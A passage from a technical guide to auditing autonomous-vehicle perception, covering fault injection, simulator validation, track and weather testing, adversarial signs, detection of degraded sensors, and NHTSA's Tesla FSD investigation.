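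Across three scenarios, DriveFI found 561 such faults in under four hours. Simulating them took about 54 more hours, and 460 led to a hazard, mostly a collision with a pedestrian. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the system first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards.

Guided search is clearly more efficient than random testing, though probably by less than these figures suggest. The 460 hazards are about one in 640 of all the combinations, so 5,000 random draws from the same list should have found about eight. But almost half of the random injections were the bit errors in Nvidia's system, most of which never reached a command.

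*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies guided search to sensor faults. Its tool, FADE, covers 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. For a tilted lidar, FADE starts with several random angles and runs the Apollo driving system in the same scene with and without the fault. It scores each angle by how much closer the fault brings the car to a collision and how much it changes the car's path. It then combines and alters the best angles, stopping when they stay the same for three rounds. A violation counts only if the car behaved safely without the fault.

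The table shows the average number of violations for each fault, with 100 scenarios tested per fault.

| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of line | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved from its position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Rain on the camera lens; rain, snow or dirt on the lidar | 10.2 | 85.8 |
| Broken lens; lost laser beams | 34.2 | 60.8 |

Apollo coped well with a misaligned camera because it relies on lidar for the positions of objects. When the lidar was misaligned, the camera could not correct the error. The search also found a more unusual failure, in which a yellowish tint in the camera image made Apollo mistake a yellow traffic light for green and drive through.

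Random settings found fewer violations than the search did in the same number of attempts. The high counts for lidar show that the search could find a harmful angle in most scenes, not that every small knock is dangerous, and they depend on the largest angle the search was allowed to try. FADE also counts a violation if the car fails to reach its destination or blocks another road user. A car that noticed the fault and pulled over safely could fail the test, so an auditor should ask for the number of collisions separately.

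Neither tool measures how often dangerous faults occur, because both search for the worst cases. Estimating that rate from their results requires a correction called importance sampling.

### Checking the simulator

The best evidence that a simulator can be trusted comes from running the same test in simulation and in reality. Tian and colleagues did this with a real car running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. For each of five faults, they selected ten violations from the simulations and recreated them with the car. They did this five times, with a new selection each time.

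| Fault on the real car | Simulated violations that also occurred in reality |
|---|---|
| Paper covering part of the camera lens | 60% |
| Confetti on the camera lens | 62% |
| Lidar moved | 80% |
| Lidar turned | 82% |
| Strong flashlight aimed at camera and lidar | 92% |

This supports the lidar results well and the camera results less strongly. However, the team selected only cases in which the simulated car had failed, so the experiment measures the simulator's false alarms but not how often a car passes in simulation and fails on the road, which is the more dangerous mistake. An auditor should therefore include in the real tests some runs that the car passed in simulation.

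Auditors also need to check the sensor models. They can recreate a recorded scene in the simulator, run the same detector on the real and simulated data, and compare how often it misses objects at each distance and how long the misses last. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) includes a similar comparison, in which an error model missed objects about as often as the real lidar detector. Piazzoni and colleagues require more than matching errors. They consider an error model valid only if the car behaves as it would with its real perception system, and proving this for a model built from real data takes physical tests.

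Results can also depend on settings that nobody has measured precisely. In the fog example, a car travelling at 24 m/s can only just stop in time. If the simulated brakes respond 0.2 seconds later, it hits the truck at almost 7 m/s. An auditor should vary such settings within their plausible range and treat a pass as reliable only if the system passes across the whole range.

The choice of fault model can matter even more. Tian and colleagues ran their search with their own faults and with similar ones from an older benchmark. Too much light in the camera image caused 28.1 violations with their version and 9.6 with the benchmark's, while misaligned sensors caused 95.9 and 52.5. A developer who could choose between the two could get fewer violations by using the benchmark's faults.

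Some recent simulators use a network trained on recorded drives to generate what the sensors would register next, instead of calculating images from 3D models. GAIA-2, from the British company Wayve (2025), generates video for several cameras, and the Waymo World Model (2026) generates lidar data as well. The output of these learned simulators can look very realistic, but it is harder to audit. In a conventional simulator, the auditor can look up how strongly the fog absorbs light, while a learned one may have no such setting. If its training data contained few cracked lenses, it may generate a convincing image of damage that no real lens would produce. It could also drop a pedestrian from the scene, and the auditor would then wrongly blame the detector for missing someone who was not in the image.

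An auditor can check a learned simulator by giving it the first seconds of a real drive that it was not trained on, along with the car's actual steering and braking, and comparing its output with what the sensors recorded. For fault injection, it is probably safer to let the network generate a clean scene and then add the fault with a formula whose settings the auditor knows.

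## Testing real machines on tracks, in weather chambers and on roads

A physical test puts the real machine in front of real fog, a real sign or a soft dummy, so it can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to build into a simulation. But each run takes time and money, and the light and weather change between runs. A test that nobody can repeat can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or whether new software has fixed it.

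### Measuring the fog, rain and light

To repeat a test, the auditor has to know how much fog, rain or light reached the sensors. The usual fog instrument sends a beam of light over a known length L and measures the fraction that arrives, exp(-aL). This gives the extinction coefficient a, and the visibility is 3.9/a. In fog with 200 metres of visibility, 82% of the light reaches the end of a 10-metre beam. An error of one percentage point either way changes the calculated visibility to 188 or 213 metres. With a 50-metre beam, the same error gives 195 or 206 metres. Fog is patchy, so the auditor needs several instruments along the car's path.

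A weather chamber is a hall or tunnel in which nozzles produce fog or rain on demand. It makes tests easier to repeat, but it is often too short to reproduce distances on the road. Suppose an auditor has a 30-metre chamber and wants to recreate the earlier example, in which a lidar could just detect a truck at 61 metres in fog with 200 metres of visibility. Fog with 98 metres of visibility removes the same share of the laser light over 30 metres as the original fog does over 61. But the target is now about half as far away, so its echo is about four times as strong as on the road. The thicker fog also scatters more light straight back into the sensor. Auditors therefore need to convert a detection range measured in a chamber before comparing it with a stopping distance.

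Rain gauges measure millimetres per hour, which leaves out drop size and the car's speed. If 10 millimetres fall per hour and the drops fall at 6 m/s, a vertical sensor window moving at 20 m/s collects water at 10 × 20/6, or about 33 millimetres per hour. The same window on a parked car collects almost none in still air. A test with a parked car can therefore miss the drops on the window, which at the UK weather site sometimes did more harm than heavier rain in the air.

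The auditor tests darkness by measuring the light falling on the target, in lux, but for glare has to measure the light at the lens, along with the sun's height and direction.

These tests need special sites and a lot of money. ROADVIEW, a four-year European project on automated driving in rain, fog and snow, had a budget of €9.7 million, according to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*.

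### Targets, speeds and records

In track tests, cars brake for soft targets, foam or fabric dummies on moving platforms. A target has to look realistic to every sensor, including radar, which limits how much testers can vary it. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, left out tests of unusual targets because sensors are trained on real people and cars. If a sensor misses an oddly dressed dummy, the tester can't tell whether it would also miss a person dressed that way.

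The approach speeds should include the highest one the system should be able to handle, which is 24 m/s in the fog example. A test at 10 m/s would be too easy, since the car needs only 13 metres to stop.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for consumers, offers a good model for precise testing. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) allows the car to exceed its target speed by at most 1 km/h and, on a straight approach, to stray at most 5 centimetres from its intended path. Instruments record the car's speed, position and braking at least 100 times per second.

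The auditor should also record what perception reported, because a car can stop in time even if it detects the obstacle dangerously late. Perez and colleagues mounted a production-grade camera and radar on a car and compared their object lists with the target's true position, which they knew to within 2 centimetres. For each ten-metre band of distance, they calculated how often each sensor reported the target. In darkness the camera detected the target much less often and measured its distance less accurately, while the radar was hardly affected. If a car needs 43 metres to stop, an auditor can use such a record to check whether it reliably detects the target at that distance.

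An auditor can test how much a car depends on one sensor by covering it or disconnecting it. A disconnected camera sends no images, but a covered one still sends black frames, which the software may treat as an empty road at night. Many cars switch off automatic braking in either case. The test then shows how the car handles a lost sensor, but not whether the remaining sensors could have detected a truck ahead.

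The pass rule has to be set before the first run. Under Euro NCAP's procedure, the manufacturer predicts the result for every combination of speed and impact point before testing begins. For a pedestrian crossing from the near side at night, there are 30 combinations, and the laboratory tests five chosen at random. A wrong prediction lowers the score. If a run fails, the manufacturer can pay for two more, and both must succeed. A car that succeeds in 70% of runs would pass about 85% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7²). Because retries make any system look better, the auditor should ask for the results of every run, including the failed ones.

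### Adversarial signs on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues, who had simulated adversarial stop signs, later tested printed ones on real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They used stickers designed to hide a sign from the software, taken from three earlier papers. In those papers, the stickers had fooled software they weren't designed for 52% of the time on average.

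The team drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 towards stop signs and speed limit signs. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed ordinary signs in three out of three runs. The team then tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the detector used to design the attack, with three runs each. The attack never worked in 28 of the combinations. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

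Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign. These cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attack has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it has only a 35% chance of hiding the sign throughout. From road measurements, the team calculated that an attack that succeeds 57% of the time on average across distances would succeed only 7% of the time against a car with such a memory.

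Memory makes the opposite attack easier, because a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If the sign has a 10% chance of fooling the car at each of ten moments, the attack succeeds 65% of the time.

However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it. Attacks may also have failed because the cars' software differs too much from the academic detectors used to design the stickers.

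The test may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. The cars drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit on the car park roof where the tests took place, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign. At 35 mph they would have taken about three seconds and had far fewer chances to detect the sign and store it in memory.

Three runs are also very few, since an attack that works half the time will fail in all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed the results, because each approach already gives the car many chances to detect the sign. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light, which they had kept between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, would have changed during that time.

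The researchers' safeguards are worth copying. They made sure that nobody else was on the roof and nobody could see the altered signs from a public road, and they informed the manufacturers. They also agreed not to reveal which car was which. This protects drivers from attackers, but it means the owners of the vulnerable model don't know about the problem.

### Pedestrians in the dark

Safety organisations have got much clearer results by testing complete cars in darkness. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a dummy crossing the road at night, varying the dummy's clothes and the light on the crossing, for *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The table shows the average percentage of speed that two of the cars, with low beams on, lost before reaching the dummy. 100% means that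 the car stopped.

| Car | Light on crossing | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

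The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in all but one run, so the task was possible with the technology of the time.

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the dummy wearing the strips, which resemble those on road workers' clothing. More light also made some results worse, so an auditor can't test only the darkest and brightest conditions and assume the rest fall in between. The CR-V's good result in a known scenario did not carry over when the dummy's clothes changed. IIHS had given it the second-best rating, "advanced", in an earlier night test, in which the dummies always wore black shirts and blue trousers.

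Crash data show the same pattern. IIHS reports that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has almost no effect on dark roads.

Newer cars seem to do better. For its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the American Automobile Association tested four models from 2024 and 2025 at the same speed. At night they avoided the dummy 60% of the time, compared with 0% in a similar test in 2019. But the result depends heavily on which four cars were chosen. If each had the same number of runs, replacing one that always stops with one that never does would lower the overall rate by 25 percentage points. High-visibility clothing again had mixed effects at night, from better avoidance to complete loss of detection.

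There is less public evidence on rain. In AAA's *Rained Out* (2021), cars hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph, and left their lane in 69% of lane-keeping runs. These results are now dated, since the cars included 2020 models. AAA told Good Morning America that it had built a device to wet the windscreen as a rainstorm would. This tests a camera behind the glass but leaves out rain in the air, which also affects what the camera can see.

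### Staged hazards on a Chinese motorway

In July 2025 the Chinese car platform Dongchedi, working with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a test that sent 36 cars with driver assistance into staged hazards at around 120 km/h on a closed section of motorway. ITC.ua's *Tesla prevents 216 accidents in a large-scale test of autonomous driving systems* lists six scenarios, including a parked car that appears when the vehicle ahead changes lanes, roadworks at night and a wild boar running onto the road.

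The Tesla Model 3 and Model X passed five of the six scenarios, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025). No car passed every scenario in the full test, which also included city streets, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*.

Press coverage disagreed on the basic numbers. The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) refers to 216 crashes, while the headline on ITC.ua refers to 216 accidents that Tesla prevented. Thirty-six cars in six scenarios make 216 runs, so 216 is probably the number of runs. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) puts the number of highway tests at 183.

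If 216 is the number of attempts, each car had one try at each scenario, which is too few to rank the cars. A car with a 50% chance of passing each scenario would have an 11% chance of passing at least five of the six. Among 36 such cars, about four would do so by luck.

Small differences in timing between test runs can also change the result. At 120 km/h, a car that takes half a second to start braking, then slows at 6 m/s², needs 109 metres to stop. If the car ahead swerves around an obstacle a tenth of a second later in one run than in another, the car behind has 3.3 metres less room to stop. That can turn a stop just short of the obstacle into a collision at 23 km/h.

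The test is still a useful demonstration that many cars on sale could fail in situations drivers plausibly meet, at speeds most laboratories avoid. Those failures are better evidence than the ranking. An auditor could take the test's scenarios, control the timing and repeat each one.

### Drones and small robots

Drones and small robots are cheaper to crash, so researchers can repeat the tests more often. In the 2015 study of sound and gyroscopes, the drone crashed in all 20 attempts, which is far stronger evidence than three out of three. But the speaker was on the drone, and sound from a small source loses 6 decibels with every doubling of distance. To have the same effect from 10 metres as from 10 centimetres, a speaker has to be 40 decibels louder, which takes 10,000 times the power. An auditor should therefore measure the loudness at the gyroscope and report how far away a realistic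 speaker could be and still produce it. A net protects bystanders, but a tight tether may hold up a drone that would otherwise fall.

The 2025 test of a lidar attack on a small self-driving vehicle had a good control. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped in time for the same inflatable car it hit during the attack, so the attack probably caused the crash.

The low speed also affects how close to the obstacle the attack has to keep working. With a half-second delay and hard braking, a vehicle at 5 km/h stops in less than a metre, so the attack has to work almost until contact. At 40 km/h the vehicle needs 16 metres to stop, so an attack that ends 15 metres before the obstacle still causes a crash, but the attacker has to hide the obstacle from further away.

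An auditor can test the warehouse cart from the earlier example in the same way. The auditor smears the window of the cart's depth camera and moves a dummy towards the cart at walking pace. The cart has to detect the dummy at least 3.3 metres away. The auditor also mixes in runs with a clean window at random, to see whether the smear makes a difference.

### What a good track result leaves out

Euro NCAP runs its standard tests on a dry surface, with visibility above 1 kilometre, no rain or snow, and temperatures between 5 and 40°C. In direct sunlight, the car may not drive towards or away from the sun. These rules make the results comparable but exclude most of the conditions that degrade sensors.

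Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has also given points for robustness, meaning that a car still performs well when the test changes slightly. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe the research behind this change. Some of the cars they tested had scored well in the standard version, but their automatic braking became much less effective when there were traffic cones beside the road or the pedestrian was partly hidden.

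Euro NCAP, however, relies on the manufacturer's own road data for rain, fog, dirt and low sun. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the assessment is not fully independent. Robustness counts for only about 10% of the score, so a car can score well overall without it.

Glare from headlights is easier to stage. In a layout from Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), a car with its low beams on stands in the oncoming lane, about two metres behind the path of a crossing pedestrian dummy. The laboratory runs this test only if Euro NCAP asks for it, and the pass mark is low enough that a car approaching at 60 km/h still passes if it hits the dummy at 30 km/h.

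The test car is also in unusually good condition. Euro NCAP tests a new car, and the manufacturer can ask for up to 100 kilometres of driving beforehand to calibrate its sensors. Nobody has scratched its lens, replaced its windscreen or bumped its radar. An auditor testing a fleet should add at least one car with high mileage and one with a replaced sensor. Some runs should start straight after a cold night outdoors, before heaters have cleared the windows.

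A software update can make all the results out of date. The auditor should record the car's software version before and after testing, and repeat the hardest runs after every update that affects perception or braking. Otherwise the developer could fix only the scenarios in the report and not similar ones.

### A sample test matrix

The matrix below is for a car that drives on motorways in fog with visibility down to 200 metres. The target is a stopped vehicle in the car's lane. The speeds come from the stopping calculation, and the numbers of runs are a compromise between stronger evidence and lower cost.

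| Condition | What to measure | Speeds (m/s) | Runs per speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Visibility over 1 km, over 2,000 lux | 10, 20, 24 | 5 |
| Fog | Visibility of 190 to 210 m along the approach | 10, 20, 24 | 10 |
| Rain | 10 mm per hour, drops on the sensor windows | 10, 20, 24 | 10 |
| Night with oncoming headlights | 1 lux at the target before the headlights go on | 10, 20, 24 | 10 |
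| Low sun ahead | Light at the lens, height of the sun | 10, 20, 24 | 10 |
| Camera covered, clear day | Share of the lens covered | 10, 20 | 5 |
| Radar disconnected, clear day | Time of disconnection | 10, 20 | 5 |
| Fog, empty lane | Same as for fog | 20, 24 | 10 |

The car passes a run with a target if it adds the target to its object list while still at least 13, 43 or 60 metres away, depending on the speed, and stops without touching it. In the empty lane, it passes if it does not brake for an object that isn't there. With a covered or disconnected sensor, it also passes if it does not set off. If one run fails, the whole row fails. The auditor repeats a run only if the speed or the weather was outside the limits, and reports every repeat.

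This makes 175 runs, or about 29 hours of testing at ten minutes per run. The calendar time is longer, because the 30 low-sun runs alone take five days if the sun is low enough for only an hour a day. Few chambers are long enough for a car at 24 m/s, so the auditor either waits for natural fog or splits the fog test into two parts. The first part measures how far the sensors can detect the target in a fog chamber. The second takes place on a clear track, where software hides the target until the car is within that distance.

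The developer will probably know the test matrix in advance, so the auditor should keep a few variations secret, such as cones beside the lane or a target turned at an angle. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence of a low failure rate, because ten runs per speed can easily miss a failure that happens once in a hundred approaches.

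## Testing whether the machine notices that its sensors are degraded

Even good sensors will sometimes detect too little for the machine's speed, and the machine has to notice when this happens. An auditor has to test this ability, called degradation detection, separately from object detection, because a car that brakes correctly for every target in clear air may still enter a fog bank at full speed.

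### Ways to notice a bad sensor

A blockage detector searches the camera image for a patch that stays the same while the car moves, such as one left by mud. It often misses a thin film that blurs the whole image and has no edges. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that condensation can form inside Tesla's camera housings and that the system sometimes fails to detect it, but gives no figures on how often this happens.

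A glare detector counts pixels at their maximum value. It can miss sunlit dust, which lowers contrast without saturating any pixels. It can also miss a small patch of glare if its threshold is too high. A truck 2.5 metres wide and 4 metres high, 60 metres ahead, fills about 0.4% of the image from a camera with a field of view of 60 by 40 degrees, so glare over that small area is enough to hide it.

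Self-tests check a sensor's voltage, temperature, frame count and time stamps. They catch a loose plug or a frozen image, but they miss fog, because the hardware still works as designed in it.

Consistency checks between sensors can show that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) adds the robot's commands as evidence. Its method predicts what perception would output under each possible fault and compares the predictions with the actual output. Suppose a robot is told to turn at 10 degrees per second. Its camera data show that rate, but its lidar data show 2 degrees per second. Because the camera data match the command, the lidar is probably at fault, unless the wheels have slipped. Neither kind of comparison helps if fog hides a truck from every sensor.

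Out-of-distribution scores measure how different an image is from the network's training images. A harmless novelty, such as an oddly painted bus, can trigger an alarm, while fog can go unflagged if the training data included plenty of it. The detector may still fail to find a truck in fog, even after training on foggy images.

Uncertainty scores use the network's confidence in its own output. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) warns that a detector may stay highly confident after the image has become much worse, which delays the fallback until the system is already unsafe. Most detectors also assign confidence values only to objects they report, so a truck hidden by fog gets no value.

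The monitor in that paper therefore looks for patterns of uncertainty across the whole image and combines them into one health score, from near zero (critical) to near one (healthy). The monitor multiplies the score's components so that one severe problem can dominate. If four components are at 0.95 and one is at 0.1, their average is still 0.78, but their product is 0.08. The disadvantage is that five components at 0.9, each perhaps harmless, multiply to 0.59. The score also doesn't depend on the task, so an auditor still has to find out how far ahead the car can detect a truck when the score is, say, 0.6.

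Each method misses some failures, so some designs combine several. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses a function monitor and an anomaly monitor. A function monitor generally checks whether the system's behaviour breaks a safety rule, while an anomaly monitor checks whether the system's input is unusual. The aim is to keep the vehicle operating, perhaps with reduced functions, after perception has failed.

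### Missed alarms and false alarms

To count right and wrong alarms, the auditor needs a definition of "degraded" that doesn't come from the detector under test. A useful one is that the sensors' detection range is shorter than the car's stopping distance. In the fog example, the lidar's range is 61 metres. The car needs 43 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 90 metres from 30 m/s, so the lidar counts as degraded only at the higher speed.

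The table shows a made-up example of 10,000 minutes of driving, 100 of them with degraded sensors. The detector raises an alarm in 90% of the degraded minutes and 2% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors degraded | 90 minutes. The car slows or the driver takes over, and the trip takes longer. | 10 minutes. The car drives too fast to stop for what it can't detect. |
| Sensors fine | 198 minutes. The car slows for nothing, and the driver learns to ignore the alarm. | 9,702 minutes. Normal driving, at no cost. |

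Only 90 of the 288 alarm minutes (31%) are justified, because degradation is so rare that even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones. If drivers complain, the developer may raise the alarm threshold, which removes false alarms but also some real ones.

The right threshold depends on what the alarm does. If a missed minute of degradation is 1,000 times as bad as a minute of false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile once the probability of degradation exceeds about 0.1%. A loud warning at that threshold would sound so often that drivers would stop reacting to it. Slowing down a little is less annoying, so a car could slow down at a low threshold and sound the warning at a higher one.

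An alarm that comes too late to help should count as no alarm. To test for this, the auditor can thicken the fog step by step, in a chamber or on recorded data, and check that the alarm starts before the detection range falls below the stopping distance. The auditor also needs runs with clean sensors, because otherwise a detector that always raises an alarm would pass. In some runs, dirt should build up over hours, since a detector that compares each image only with recent ones may never notice a slow change.

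### How early the alert has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped truck, and an alert sounds two seconds before impact, when the truck is 60 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, which leaves 15 metres. Stopping from this speed takes 75 metres of hard braking, so the car hits the truck at about 27 m/s, almost as fast as it would without the alert.

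If the driver is watching the road, the alert has to come when the truck is 120 metres away, four seconds before impact, to prevent the crash. A driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking needs the alert when the truck is 225 metres away.

A lidar with a range of 61 metres in fog can't detect the truck at 120 metres, so the fog has to trigger the alert. The car then has to slow down before its lidar can detect whether anything is ahead. The table shows how far the car travels between entering the fog at 30 m/s and slowing to 24 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within 61 metres. The times are assumptions.

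| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognises the fog | 2 s | 60 m |
| System decides to slow down | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Car slows to 24 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² | 3 s | 81 m |
| Total | 5.5 s | 156 m |

The car travels those 156 metres too fast to stop for a truck that appears at the edge of its lidar's range. If the system prompts a driver to slow down instead of slowing the car itself, the driver's reaction time adds another 45 metres. Braking harder would shorten the distance but increase the risk of a rear-end crash, because the driver behind is in the same fog.

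### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD is mostly about late or missing alerts. FSD requires a supervising driver, so when the cameras can't see far enough, the car depends on that driver to notice. The investigation began on 17 October 2024 with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The agency estimated that 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

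NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million Tesla vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA first described the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 18 March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it had narrowed the problem to a failure to detect when the cameras were impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

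Tesla's degradation detection system dates from mid-2021, when the company began removing radar from its cars. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted the crash report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released that update or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Affecting a crash doesn't necessarily mean preventing it, and the update apparently would not have changed the other six.

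Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes Tesla may have under-reported them as a result. Senator Markey's office points out in a letter that a car sends Tesla no data if a crash destroys its communication system.

Outsiders can check little of this. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's replies has no public version, because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) for data on eight incidents, Tesla argues that publishing the data would show competitors how its software works and how it investigates incidents.

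The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD's detection system can miss ordinary fog, glare and dust. They don't show how often it does, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times the system raised an alarm in similar conditions and the driver took over safely. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare, so even a full answer would not give a crash rate for those conditions.

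Tesla's answers to NHTSA's latest questions were due on 12 August 2026, but the agency extended the deadline for one answer to 23 September (NHTSA, 2026). By early December it had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. Electrek reports that an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one would be expected to end by September 2027.

### NHTSA's questions as an audit checklist

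NHTSA's July 2026 information request is a good starting point for auditing any such system. The table restates the request's most useful questions in general terms and adds a way to check each answer.

| Request | Question for the developer | Check by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | What counts as a "regression", and has the definition changed? | Apply one definition to all software versions |
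| 7 | In which conditions does the system keep driving, in which does it hand over, and which can't it recognise? | Test at least one condition from each group |
| 7 | How much time passes from the first view of the fog to recognition, to the decision, to the alert and to disengagement? | Convert the times to distances at top speed |
| 8 | How far away does each sensor detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare? | Compare with the stopping distance |
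| 13 | What triggers each alert, and can the driver turn it off? | Measure how fast ordinary drivers react |
| 14 | Why did the alerts change, and what tests supported the change? | Compare reaction times with the old and new alerts |
| 15 | How many right and wrong alarms did the detector give, and how much of the test data showed fog, glare or dust? | Repeat the count on recordings the developer hasn't seen |
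| 16 | Did changes that reduced false braking also cause more misses? | Run both versions on the same recordings |

The answers to requests 7 and 8 are most useful together. Suppose a developer reports that its car detects a stopped vehicle at 100 metres in a certain fog. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes by itself, it can stop within 90 metres and avoid a crash. If it instead hands control to the driver when it detects the vehicle, the driver needs 120 metres to stop, so the car crashes despite the same sensor performance.

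Request 14 is about Tesla's decision in 2024 to change its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. Tesla's reasons are not public. It may have wanted to make false alarms less annoying, but drivers must look at the screen to notice a silent alert, and that could easily take longer than the 1.5 seconds in the example. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's advertising matches what the system can do. One of its 15 examples is a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which gives drivers who believe it little reason to prepare to take over.

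Tesla asked for more time on request 16 because of its last part, a request for studies showing that the changes made to reduce false braking were effective. The part before it, which may be the most important question in the letter, is about trade-offs such as a rise in missed detections. NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking partly because complaints had fallen, but fewer complaints would be bad news if the software had become less sensitive to real obstacles.

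The questionnaire has gaps that an auditor should fill. Request 8 is for maximum distances, but a sensor that detects a truck at 100 metres once in ten attempts isn't reliable at that distance. The auditor should ask for the distance at which detection is reliable. Request 8 also omits airborne dust, one of the conditions NHTSA is investigating. The letter's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car's own equipment may overcome, such as general rain (with wipers) and darkness (with headlights), but track tests in the dark suggest that headlights often aren't enough.

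### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Tesla maintains that its cameras handle these conditions. When an analyst asked about glare, fog and dust in April 2025, Elon Musk replied that glare does not blind the cameras, according to Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). A processor normally turns the sensor's light measurements into a picture, a step that Musk said washes out the image and adds noise. Tesla skips this step and feeds the measurements directly to the network, a method he called direct photon counting. He said that the car can therefore drive almost straight at the sun and see in what looks like total darkness, and that it probably sees slightly better in fog than the average person.

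The method could well help with glare, because the raw measurements keep differences in brightness that are lost when they are compressed into a picture for human eyes. But it can't recover light that the sensor never measured. If a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and the sun would produce 50,000, it reads 10,000, the same as for any other light that fills it. The method also can't undo the scattering of light in fog or dust. Musk gave no test results on the call. NHTSA has asked Tesla for them, and for an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash.

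Musk opposes radar because he thinks a poor second sensor can make the combined system worse. In messages that Electrek published, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. He argued that ordinary radar now added more noise than information, so cameras alone were safer. On the earnings call he also argued from cost, guessing that a Tesla costs at most a quarter as much as a Waymo car. Cheaper sensors could prevent more crashes overall if they put a safety system into many more cars and that system is safer than the drivers it assists.

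The argument that radar is noisy has some merit, because coarse radar reports ghost objects and a planner that brakes for each of them is dangerous. However, complaints about Teslas braking for no reason rose around the time the company removed radar, which casts doubt on the claim that radar was the main source of such errors. The claim that no suitable radar exists is also out of date, since Electrek notes that high-resolution imaging radar is now widely available. Before the change, Tesla's engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

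Radar also gives the car something to compare the camera with. If radar detects a large object 100 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the car has a reason to slow down even if it can't determine which is right. A car with only cameras has to judge from the images alone whether they are good enough. Having several cameras helps when there is mud on one lens, but fog affects them all.

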